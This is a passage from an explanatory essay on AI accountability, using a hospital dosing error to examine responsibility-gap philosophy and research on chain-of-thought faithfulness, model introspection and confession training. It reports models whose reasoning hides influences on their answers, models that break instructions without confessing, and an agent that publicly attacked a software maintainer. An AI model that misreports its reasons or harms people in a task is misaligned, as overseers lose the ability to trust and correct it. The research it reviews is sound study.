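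Evidence from software also differs from a colleague's word because a colleague vouches for what she tells the board, and the board can blame her if she made it up. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that if nobody can hold machines responsible, this limits when their outputs can give people reasons to believe anything. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who thinks that asserting something partly means taking on a duty to justify it. The board could still use the software's output as it uses a thermometer reading, which it can check against other thermometers.

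Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that artificial agents could be morally accountable without being morally responsible. In their terms, an agent is accountable for good or evil if it is the source, and responsible only if it also has the right intentions. They compared such agents with search-and-rescue dogs, and suggested that people could deal with a harmful agent by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. This is a much weaker sense of "accountable" than Bovens's, because the agent doesn't have to explain anything to anyone.

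Even in Bovens's sense, someone can be accountable without being to blame, as Novelli, Floridi and colleagues note in the case of strict liability. This leaves room for an AI system that answers questions but is never to blame.

### The responsibility gap

People ask whether machines could bear blame partly because they fear that nobody else could. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, trace this fear to Andreas Matthias, who described the responsibility gap in 2004. His argument runs roughly as follows:

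1. It is wrong to blame people for harm that they could not have foreseen or prevented.
2. A system that learns can cause such harm even when it works as its designers intended.
3. The system itself is not a fit target for blame.
4. Therefore, nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the harm that such systems cause.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to a weapon that chooses its own targets and commits a war crime. The programmers may have warned buyers that it could attack the wrong people, and once the weapon has learned from experience, blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander did not control the weapon's choice, and nobody can punish the machine. Sparrow believes that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

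This argument is weakest on the commander's responsibility. Sparrow accepts that if the weapon is merely unpredictable, the commander is like an officer who orders long-range artillery fire and is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. He thinks autonomy involves more than unpredictability, but admits that the difference "must remain somewhat mysterious". Without an explanation of that difference, the commander can answer for deciding to use a weapon she knew was unpredictable.

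Defenders of the gap can reply that a system may be unpredictable in individual cases but safer overall, so someone who chose it may have done nothing wrong. This seems right, but it may show only that some of these harms are nobody's fault, like many ordinary accidents.

Vallor and Vierkant doubt that a lack of knowledge and control sets AI apart, because people often lack both. They imagine a doctor who misses a diagnosis and cannot say why, even in hindsight, but is still responsible. If gaps in self-knowledge always removed responsibility, people would rarely be responsible for what they do.

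John Danaher added in 2016 that people who suffer a serious harm want to find someone who deserves punishment. He called it a "retribution gap" when this desire has no suitable target, and feared that people would fill the gap with scapegoats. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* examines such attitudes in the United States, Japan and Germany, using a case based on Sparrow's. Participants were fairly willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. If people react like this outside surveys, blaming the wrong thing is a greater danger than finding nobody to blame.

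Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that we hold others responsible in many ways, often because we want the future to go better, whether or not anyone deserves to suffer. Vallor and Vierkant report that he compares AI systems to dogs that bite, since people already have ways of answering for what a dog does. Tigard is right that people can do a lot when nobody is to blame, but this does not answer Matthias's question about who deserves blame. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) offers another way to dissolve the problem, arguing that the gap is either the familiar problem of many hands or, if we accept that collectives can be responsible, a problem about collective agency.

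### Responding to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person is morally responsible for an act only if the mechanism that produced it, such as her ordinary deliberation, is "moderately reasons-responsive" and her own. A moderately reasons-responsive mechanism recognises reasons in an understandable pattern, including some moral reasons, and can act on them. Dosing software would fail this test if it lowered the dose for a patient with weak kidneys but raised it again if the kidneys were weaker still. A person makes the mechanism her own partly by coming to see herself as a fair target of praise and blame from others.

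Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that software fails even the first part. In *Moral zombies* (2021), she argues that good reasons cannot persuade an algorithm, because people can only program it one way or another. Her example is algorithms that find customers for expensive, low-quality American colleges by looking for people in poor areas who have clicked on payday loan advertisements. These algorithms cannot wonder whether it is right to prey on vulnerable people, or decide to quit.

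This argument is convincing for advertising software but less so for language models. A user can object to a model's recommendation, and the model may change it for the rest of the conversation. Véliz could reply that the objection is still only an instruction, because nothing matters to the model. She makes the same point about a robot that offers to carry someone's shopping without knowing what aching arms feel like.

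Fischer and Ravizza's test concerns patterns of response, so people can partly check whether a model passes it without settling what the model feels. They would need to try bad objections as well as good ones, because a system that changes its answer whenever someone complains is responding to pressure, and a nurse who did the same would be servile rather than accountable.

### Receiving a moral demand

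When we blame someone, we usually address him as well as judge him. In a 1962 essay, the British philosopher P. F. Strawson distinguished reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, from the objective attitude we take towards someone we only want to manage or treat. *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, a study of people's feelings towards AI companions, quotes his remark that if your attitude to someone is wholly objective, "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". People also get angry with printers, so resentment alone doesn't make its target a suitable party to a quarrel.

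Gary Watson developed Strawson's idea in 1987 by treating blame as a form of communication, which makes sense only if its target can understand the demand behind it. This explains why people exempt small children from blame. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Stephen Darwall imagines a man standing on a woman's painful foot. She could try to make him sympathise with her, or she could demand that he move. The demand gives him a different kind of reason to move, which depends on her authority to make the demand and on his ability to recognise that authority and hold himself to what it requires.

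Véliz uses almost the same case. She imagines a "moral zombie", which behaves exactly as a person does but feels nothing. She doubts that a being that has never felt pain is responding to the victim's reason when it takes its foot away. Darwall's distinction suggests the reply that the zombie might be responding to the victim's right to make the demand rather than to the victim's pain.

But recognising someone's right to ask for an explanation is difficult too. Dosing software that explained itself as readily to a stranger as to the patient or the board would not be recognising anyone's authority. Engineers could give it a list of people who may question it, but like the hospital's own list, it would miss reasonable claims that nobody had foreseen. The software would also have to stick to what it had accepted when nobody was checking.

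### Has a language model grasped a thick concept?

An agent would presumably have to understand words such as "cruel" and "accountable" to understand moral demands. Language models use these words fluently, which bears on McDowell's premise that nobody could learn which cases an evaluative word covers without understanding the evaluation. Suppose a model sorted the hospital's awkward cases as the staff do. It would not count the nurse's false confession as accountable, but it would count the two-day delay while another nurse checked the records. If the model understood no evaluations, it would be the outsider McDowell thought impossible.

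The first of two objections to this conclusion is that the model's success would not give McDowell's opponents the neutral description they need. Developers train models on text in which insiders constantly praise, excuse and condemn each other. Learning from this text is more like growing up hearing the community talk than like recording its movements, so the model might never have relied on a neutral description.

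Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith challenged this reply in 2000. People learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. They argued that this would be a mystery if the examples shared no pattern that a neutral description could capture. A trained model might seem to prove them right, since it is a physical device that turns text into verdicts, and everything it does can be described neutrally in numbers.

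But the same could be said of a nurse's brain, so the model adds less to their argument than it first appears to. The text it classifies may also contain evaluative words such as "honest" or "legitimate", and if so, the model does not start from neutral descriptions. The hospital also could not write checklist items from a pattern spread across billions of numbers.

The other way to defend McDowell is to say that the model does understand the evaluation. Like Bernard Williams's anthropologist, it might grasp the point of a community's values without sharing them. Véliz's discussion of psychopaths suggests why such understanding would not be enough for blame. Psychopaths can talk about moral arguments, and some have high IQs, but they feel no guilt, shame or sympathy for their victims. She concludes that they cannot appreciate morality, though someone could reply that they understand it but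 are not moved by it.

"Grasping" accountability could therefore mean applying the word correctly to new cases, understanding why people care about accountability, or caring about it oneself. Correct use is good evidence that a model can apply the word, weaker evidence that it understands why people care, and hardly any evidence that the model itself cares.

A useful test would need cases unlike those in the training text. A researcher could invent an organisation with unfamiliar roles, change a single fact, such as whether the questioner had a right to ask, and see whether the model's verdict changed. She could also add flattering or damning language that should not affect the verdict. A model that passed could help a hospital sort incident reports, but passing would not show whether the model applied the concept to its own conduct.

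### Something to lose

Sparrow argues that to hold someone responsible, we must be able to imagine punishing or rewarding them, and that punishment requires suffering. He considers docking a robot's wages, restraining it, giving it electric shocks and destroying it, but argues that none of these would count as punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move us to pity or remorse. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Sparrow adds that a machine that could suffer would defeat its own purpose, because we should then be as concerned about losing it in battle as about losing a soldier.

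For Véliz, feeling is even more fundamental, because beings that feel nothing cannot value anything and so cannot act for moral reasons. An AI system's "values" would be items on a list with numbers attached. *When Doctors and AI Interact* agrees with her and adds the condition that an agent must be aware of its decisions as its own.

A functionalist would object that anything that acts like a moral agent is one. Véliz replies that engineers can give software only proxies for morality. For example, a rule against making people cry fails when a doctor has to vaccinate a child, and adding exceptions will never cover every case. This reply works better against software that follows written rules than against a model that has learned from examples. Véliz also argues that if we call algorithms moral agents, their makers will escape blame and become reckless. That is a good reason to be careful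 with the term, but it isn't evidence about whether algorithms are moral agents.

*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* defends nearly the opposite view, that some realistic AI systems can be blameworthy in the sense that their conduct is attributable to them. It also points out that writers on the responsibility gap often mean different things by "responsibility". Sparrow asks whether a machine could deserve punishment, whereas the philosopher Maximilian Kiener asks about the obligation to explain and justify conduct. Even if Sparrow is right that nobody can punish a machine, an AI system might still be a respondent.

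Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) think the problem goes beyond punishment. In *No One to Blame*, they reviewed 15 papers, analysed 27 interviews with AI professionals and concluded that AI systems lack capacities that accountability requires and that better engineering cannot supply. One engineering manager told them that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". Remarks like this are evidence of what professionals believe, not of what machines could become. The paper's central argument, which is stronger, is that sanctions cannot work on a system that cannot understand or experience consequences.

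That argument applies to sanctions that work through fear, shame or loss, and does not rule out a system that changes its conduct after criticism. But if engineers retrain the dosing software after the overdose, that is a repair rather than a penalty, and somebody needs a reason to make it. Kun holds that there is no accountability without sanctions, and for now an effective sanction has to reach a person or a firm.

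### The vulnerability gap

Vallor and Vierkant think it matters that someone has something to lose because responsible agency is a skill that needs constant practice, more like mountain biking than lactose intolerance. People keep practising it partly because others resent their failures, which makes them feel shame or fear exclusion. An AI system is not vulnerable to these reactions, which Vallor and Vierkant call the vulnerability gap.

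The gap can exist even when people are involved. In one example, a doctor who gives a patient the wrong diagnosis in person risks her reputation, her confidence and her job. In a second version, the patient uploads his test results to an automated system, and a professional who never meets him occasionally checks a sample of its diagnoses. The same error leaves him disabled, but nobody has the relationship with him that the first doctor had.

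Vallor and Vierkant raise the same objection to Tigard, who proposes in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* that people should demand answers from technology. In their view, an exchange of information leaves out much of what happens when one person answers to another. The exchange may still be worth having, because a patient gains something by learning why the software chose her dose, even if nothing is at stake for the software.

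For Vallor and Vierkant, answering can also involve more than explaining. Someone who borrows a friend's car may owe the friend help with the police report if a passing driver damages it. Similarly, the people behind an AI system can owe a patient an apology, a remedy or a change in how they work.

### Values that somebody else installed

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä notice a pattern in arguments against robot responsibility. A philosopher picks a capacity that robots lack, and engineers then claim that they can build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä grant that engineers may one day succeed with all of these capacities, including consciousness and emotion. But they argue that the robots might still not be responsible, because of how they acquired those capacities.

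Hakli and Mäkelä rely on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann works twelve hours a day because she loves philosophy. Her colleague Beth has decided, after years of reflection, that she values many other things more. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers to give Beth the same values as Ann. Mele holds that only Ann is autonomous, even though the two now think alike. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot resembles Beth because it needs at least one built-in goal before it can learn anything, and it cannot get rid of that goal.

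One objection is that nobody chooses their genes or upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that only some kinds of influence undermine autonomy. But they also say that such influence need not come from an agent. If so, evolution may have compelled people to care about pain much as an engineer compels a robot to pursue a reward.

A better way to distinguish the cases is by how far someone can revise the values they started with. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who becomes a mercenary, starts to doubt what he is doing and ends up as a peace activist. Being designed does not by itself prevent a being from changing in this way. A language model can produce criticism of its own instructions, but the developer normally decides whether to retrain it, so today's models have little control over whether they keep their values.

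### Which thing would answer?

The nurse who took the wrong box on Monday is the same person who faces the panel on Friday. If a language model chose the dose, at least three things could be the actor:

- The running instance is the single run of the program that handled this patient. It produced the dose, but it may have ended seconds later.
- The model is the set of numbers fixed by training, which every instance uses. It lasts longer, but other hospitals may be using it at the same time, as may businesses that have nothing to do with medicine.
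- The deployed product is the model together with the hospital's instructions, dose limits and patient records. Its maker may replace the model inside it without changing the product's name.

If the board opens a new session on Friday, it will be questioning an instance that did not choose the dose and knows about it only if someone supplies the records. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke called "person" a forensic term, one used to assign actions and their merit. He held that someone is the same person who did a past act only if she is conscious of having done it. On that view, the new instance could not deserve blame for Monday's dose, even if it could feel guilt.

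But answering is less demanding. A new ward manager can read her predecessor's files, explain to the board why the rota was short and change it. She speaks for the office without being guilty of causing the shortage. A new instance could speak for the product in a similar way if it had good enough records.

The product is the best candidate for a respondent because it is what people would have to change to prevent another overdose. Correcting the hospital's dose limits might be enough, in which case withdrawing the model everywhere would be excessive. But the company decides what counts as the same product. If it could make a new product just by releasing a new version under a new name, nothing would be left to answer for the old one.

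Some AI agents start other agents to do part of the work, which complicates matters even further. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the chain of agents may grow faster than anyone can trace it. In the hospital, the instance that chose the dose might have relied on another that read the chart, and both might have since stopped running.

### Organisations and relationships

Organisations also answer for the conduct of people who have left. Christian List, who developed the theory of group agency with Pettit, argued in 2021 that AI systems and organisations are both non-human agents and that we should judge them by the same standards. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* counts him among those who would dissolve the responsibility gap by allowing that AI systems can themselves be responsible. We hold hospitals to account without requiring them to feel remorse. Anyone who requires remorse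 of software must either agree with Velasquez and Rönnegard that organisations cannot be to blame, or explain why software should be treated differently.

A hospital, unlike an AI system, is made up of people who can feel shame and lose their jobs, so when a court fines it, they have reasons to change how it works. Hakli and Mäkelä point out a difference that favours machines, since a robot can act without continuous human control, while a group always remains under its members' control. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they also argue against treating humans and robots together as a single responsible agent. List's comparison is a good argument that an AI system could be a respondent, but a weaker argument that it could bear blame.

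Other philosophers think looking for a capacity inside the machine is a mistake. David Gunkel argues that we generally decide how to treat others before we know what goes on inside them, so moral status depends on how we relate to them. The risk is that people respond to appearances that somebody has designed. For example, Nguyen and colleagues quote the default template of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in which the agent is told, "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone."

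Mark Coeckelbergh's relational approach to responsibility avoids this problem. He starts from the person affected by a decision, who may demand reasons from the humans who use the technology. On this approach, the patient's claim to an explanation depends on what happened to her and on who chose to use software for her dose, not on what the software is.

### Would answerable software shield its makers?

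In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected in an article that year. They accepted that legislators could do this, since the law already treats companies as persons. But they warned that an electronic person might have no money to compensate its victims, leaving them with a legal right they could not enforce. Courts might also have no effective way to punish it, and the people behind it could use it to avoid liability.

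Some evidence supports the fear that people will shift blame onto machines. Besides the survey evidence that people partly excuse the humans involved, Nguyen and colleagues discuss an OpenClaw agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of a widely used software library after he rejected its contribution. The agent had an online identity that could pass for a human's, and its operator remained unidentified for more than a week. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. This is one person's estimate about one incident, but the case shows that an AI agent can attract attention while the human behind it stays unidentified.

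Supporters of legal status can reply that companies shield their owners too, and that the law limits the damage by requiring insurance or sometimes making the owners pay. These measures would help with compensation, but they would not deter failures unless the makers had to pay more after each one. Under maritime law in many countries, someone with a claim arising from a ship's operation can bring the case against the ship itself, and a court can order its sale, although nobody thinks the ship is to blame. This works because the owner stands to lose something valuable. It might not work for an AI system whose owner can copy the software for almost nothing.

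The hospital can use its software as a respondent without making it a legal person or deciding whether it is conscious. It can require the software to explain each dose while keeping one executive answerable for the software, just as the nurse's explanation does not excuse the ward manager from explaining the rota. People may still be tempted to take the software's answers in place of the executive's, so the hospital should require her to tell the patient whether she accepts those answers and what she has changed because of them.

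## Can an AI system give a true account of what it did?

When the board asks the dosing software why it chose ten milligrams, the software generates the explanation that it misread the patient's weight. This explanation is plausible but may be false. If the patient's chart also contained a senior doctor's guess that she would need ten milligrams, the software may have copied that guess. In that case, correcting how it reads weights would not prevent the same error with the next patient.

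A false account defeats the purpose of asking, whoever gives it. But as Kun points out, a forum often needs an actor's cooperation to learn the details of what the actor did. The board can trust the software more on some questions than on others.

### Four questions about one dose

| Question | In the hospital | Where an answer can come from |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | What weight did the software read, and what dose did it show the nurse? | Logs |
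| What caused it? | Would the dose have been different without the doctor's note? | Experiments on the software |
| What did the software take as its reasons? | Did it treat the weight or the note as grounds for the dose? | Its written reasoning, its later answers, or analysts who study its internal workings |
| Were those reasons good? | Should a doctor's guess outweigh the patient's weight? | People who understand the medicine |

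*From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) describes traceability as the ability to track the operations a system performed, and distinguishes it from interpretability, which in its technical sense means understanding how the system's logic leads to its results. Good logs provide traceability. They may also include the software's written reasoning, but that record proves only that the software wrote those words.

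Causes and reasons can differ. The nurse's tiredness helped to cause his mistake, but it was not his reason for taking the box. Similarly, if the software ignores the last page of any long chart, that could cause an overdose, but it would not be something the software treated as a reason. Engineers can look for causes without asking the software for an explanation. They can delete the doctor's note, run the case again and see whether the dose changes.

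To find out what the software treated as reasons, the board needs the software's own account or an analyst who can examine its workings. Neither can establish whether those reasons were good. The software's account may include an argument that the doctor's guess deserved more weight, but someone who knows the drug has to judge whether that argument is right.

### Does written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

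Many language models now write out intermediate reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the answer.

Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in 2023 by adding cues to prompts for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example was (A). The cues lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, but the written reasoning almost never mentioned them and instead contained other arguments for the answer the cue suggested.

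In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran similar tests on two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the amount of detail in an account was not evidence of its candour.

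Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. He put 498 multiple-choice questions to each model without a hint, and then again with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that wrong answer, he counted the hint as having influenced it. He then calculated:

> faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

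Across all models, the rate was 69.7% (7,161/10,276). It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Bigger models were not clearly more faithful.

The doctor's note in the chart is most like a hint that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. On Young's main measure, the models acknowledged this hint 53.9% of the time. A looser method, which began by searching for phrases such as "professor believes", gave 97.3%. The gap probably arises because the main measure used a language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model can mention the professor and then present the answer as its own conclusion. If the software did the same with the doctor's note, the board would learn that the note existed but not that it had determined the dose.

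The exact percentages therefore deserve caution. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's. He suggests that his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference. Even by his figure, when a hint influenced the model's answer, its reasoning did not acknowledge the hint about a quarter of the time.

Young also ran a rough keyword search on both the reasoning and the final answer that a user would see. He found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. His conclusion that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement seems too strong, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Still, a board that read only the final answer would usually miss the note's influence.

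Planted hints are artificial, but Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found unfaithful reasoning without them. For example, a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and justified each answer with a different argument. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

Some researchers think this standard is too demanding. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that an AI system's reasoning can be very useful to a monitor (a person or program that watches for misconduct) even if the reasoning leaves things out. A monitor needs only enough clues to notice trouble, but a board needs more because it has to find out what went wrong.

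Newer models are not necessarily easier to follow. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored higher than the older DeepSeek-R1 in Young's test, but in September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor.

### Can a model notice a change inside itself?

A model might write a convincing explanation without any information about its own workings. Researchers have therefore asked whether models can introspect, that is, whether they can report directly on their internal states.

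Researchers disagree about what would count as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue that a model was not introspecting when it described how it had gone about a piece of creative writing. They accept a different case as a minimal example of introspection, in which a model correctly inferred its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is.

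Lindsey (2026) sets a stricter standard for a model's report on its own internal state in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The model must not have worked out the state by reading its own earlier text. It must also have registered the state in some way before describing it, though Lindsey has only indirect evidence for this last condition.

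A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and processes them in a series of layers. To find the pattern of activations for "bread", he recorded the activations when he asked the model about bread, and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the pattern to the model's activations while asking it whether it detected an "injected thought" and what the thought was about. Because he knew what he had added, he could check the reply.

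Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer along with Opus 4, noticed and named the concept on about 20% of trials at the best setting. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. In many of the failures, the model simply denied detecting anything. When Lindsey injected the pattern for "ocean" in one trial, the model replied that it detected nothing, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey warns that even when the model named the right concept, it may have invented the other details it gave about the experience.

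In another experiment, more closely related to accountability, he inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called it an accident. But if he had also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that the model used its earlier internal state to judge what it had meant. It also shows that someone who can alter that state can make the model take responsibility for words it did not choose.

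### What the critics found

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that models detect injections as such, since a model might only register that something is odd. To test this, they added trials in which they pushed the model towards a concept through the wording of the prompt, without directly altering its activations. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

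They also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text did as well or better, so the models may not have needed any information about their activations.

A model can also detect that something has changed without being able to identify what. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two large open models. In the best layer for each measure, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections but correctly named the concept only 13.9% of the time. The wrong guesses had no apparent connection to the injected concepts, and 74.8% of them were "apple".

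Injections also made the model more likely to answer yes to strange questions. At one setting, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still think the detection is genuine, because at the settings they trust most, the model reported injected thoughts more often than it answered yes to any of the strange questions. If the dosing software worked in the same way, it might correctly tell the board that something had gone wrong on Monday but give a mistaken guess at the cause, like the model's "apple".

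In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found more detailed information inside a smaller Qwen model. When they read its internal signals and gave it a list of nine concepts to choose from, it identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that this may show only that traces of the injection persist, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that they have not shown the model recognises those traces.

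The smaller Qwen model's actual replies depended heavily on the prompt. After an injection, its average probability of reporting one was 0.3% by default, but 39.9% if it first read a document arguing that language models can introspect. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. In a Llama model, the same document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A forum could therefore get a different account from the same system by introducing its question differently.

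Training affects these reports too. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's Gemma3-27B, before its final training, claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. After training, it had no false alarms but detected only 10.8% of injections at one setting. When the researchers removed an internal pattern associated with refusing requests, it detected 63.8%, and its false-alarm rate rose to 7.3%. A model's denial may therefore partly reflect what its developers taught it to say about itself.

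There is better evidence that models can predict what they will do. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on records of that behaviour, but struggled when the behaviour involved a long output, such as a story. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) likewise reports that leading models have some privileged access to how they will behave, but this ability does not carry over easily from one task or model to another. The board could not assume that software that can predict its own answers to quiz questions can also explain a dose.

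### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried to train models directly to report honestly. In a method it calls "confessions", the model does its task and then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*, training rewards the report for honesty even if the original answer was deceptive. This resembles the hospital's promise not to discipline nurses who report their own mistakes.

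In late 2025, Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess when it broke instructions, according to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*. They tested it in situations designed to provoke misconduct, such as impossible problems on which it might cheat. OpenAI reports that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* adds that the trained model confessed much more often than the ordinary version.

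The Center for AI Safety also warns against using confessions to train away bad behaviour, because this selects for dishonest models as well as well-behaved ones. The researchers therefore kept confession training separate from the training that improves the model's abilities. A hospital would face the same problem if it promised nurses immunity and then used their reports to decide whom to promote.

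Confessions could help with accountability by giving regulators and auditors a trail to follow, as eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* suggests. However, OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, and the experiments were fairly small. Confessions also cover only breaches that the model can recognise. If the dosing software had no information that the doctor's note had influenced it, it could honestly but wrongly report that it had followed every instruction.

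### People give false explanations too

It would be unfair to hold software to a standard that people do not meet. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

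Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour much as an observer would, from common beliefs about what would plausibly cause it. Such explanations are right when those beliefs happen to match the actual cause. Lederman and Mahowald see a parallel with their "apple" results, in which a model detected a change but guessed at its content.

Experiments on "choice blindness" are even closer to Lindsey's test with the inserted word. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Some justified their choice by pointing to a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

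People can make this mistake about more serious matters. In a 2012 study, Hall and colleagues secretly reversed two of each participant's answers to a survey on moral issues, and 69% accepted at least one of the reversed answers as their own.

These experiments do not show that people never know why they act. The nurse almost certainly knows that he went ahead because no colleague was free, since he looked for one and found nobody, but he is much less likely to know how much tiredness affected him.

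### Did accountability ever depend on introspection?

When the nurse tells the ward manager that he confused two similar boxes, he is partly offering a theory about himself. The manager can check it without relying on his introspection, by looking at the shelf and asking whether other nurses have made the same mistake.

His reason for skipping the second check is different. Suppose he says that the patient was in pain and nobody was free to help. The manager can find out whether both statements are true and judge whether they justified going ahead. Having offered this justification, the nurse also cannot consistently condemn another nurse who skips the check in the same circumstances. Others can hold him to that without a perfect record of his thoughts.

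Someone could object that true motives sometimes matter a great deal. If the ward manager moves the nurse to night shifts and says she needs his experience there, that might be a good reason. But if she moved him because he complained about the rota, she has retaliated against him. A panel would want to know her motive, and a good justification would not be enough to clear her.

Even then, the panel would normally settle the matter by checking whether she moved equally experienced nurses who had not complained, and when she first thought of the change, rather than by asking her to introspect. Her sincerity affects how much the panel blames her, since lying about a motive is worse than being mistaken about it, but it does not prove her explanation correct.

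Human accountability therefore depends mostly on reasons that other people can test and commitments they can hold someone to. The software is easier to test than the nurse in one way, because engineers can run it on a thousand charts, while nobody can make the nurse repeat the same night shift. If its explanation is that it gives a patient's weight priority over a doctor's guess, engineers can change the weight or the guess and see which one alters the dose.

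Commitment is the weaker part of the software's account. The software may promise to ask for confirmation in future, but its next version may not do so. The supplier has to adopt the promise as its own, check that the software keeps it, and answer to the hospital if it does not.

### What a board can rely on now

The board can rely on complete, secure logs for what the software read and what dose it showed, but it should treat the software's written reasoning as a lead to follow up. Suppose the board thinks the doctor's note is as likely as not to have influenced the dose. Assume that the reasoning would cite the note as an influence 54% of the time if it was one, as in Young's professor test, and 10% of the time (an invented figure) if it was not.

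If the system credits the note in its reasoning, the probability that the note influenced the dose would then rise from 50% to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.10), or about 84%. If it does not, the probability would fall only to 0.46/(0.46 + 0.90), or about 34%. The board should therefore take an acknowledgement seriously but not treat its absence as proof that the note had no influence.

The board could learn much more from an experiment. Because a model's answers can vary from run to run, engineers could run the original case 50 times with the note and 50 times without it. If the software chose ten milligrams in 45 runs with the note and only 3 without it, the note affected the dose, regardless of the software's explanation about the patient's weight. The comparison would still not show whether the software treated the note as a reason or whether, for example, the extra text made it misread another part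 of the chart.

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, may eventually help answer that question. So far, most of the introspection tests have involved a single planted concept, which is far simpler than the reasons for a medical decision, and they used older models than those companies were releasing in autumn 2026. No forum should accept a system's description of its own workings based on those tests alone.

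A supplier could make its software's accounts more reliable by testing them before a hospital depends on them. It could plant known influences in realistic charts, ask the software to explain each dose, and publish how often the explanation included the real cause. It should report a separate rate for each kind of influence, since the models Young tested acknowledged an improperly obtained answer 79.4% of the time but a reminder of their own supposed previous answer only 35.5% of the time. An independent tester should choose the cases, because a supplier that knew them in advance could train its software to explain only those cases well.

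The board should also ask for the reasoning the software wrote before anyone knew about the overdose and for any later explanation, then ask about any differences between them. But none of these checks will work unless the supplier keeps the version that chose the dose and lets someone outside the company test it. If the supplier has already replaced that version, the board may be unable to find out whether a fluent explanation is true.

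## How would an AI agent be built to take part in accountability?

A board that examines dosing software after an overdose depends on whatever records and versions the supplier happened to keep. Some computer scientists want to design software from the start to account for its work. Most of them study multi-agent systems, in which several programs, called agents, act on their own and must cooperate with each other and sometimes with people.

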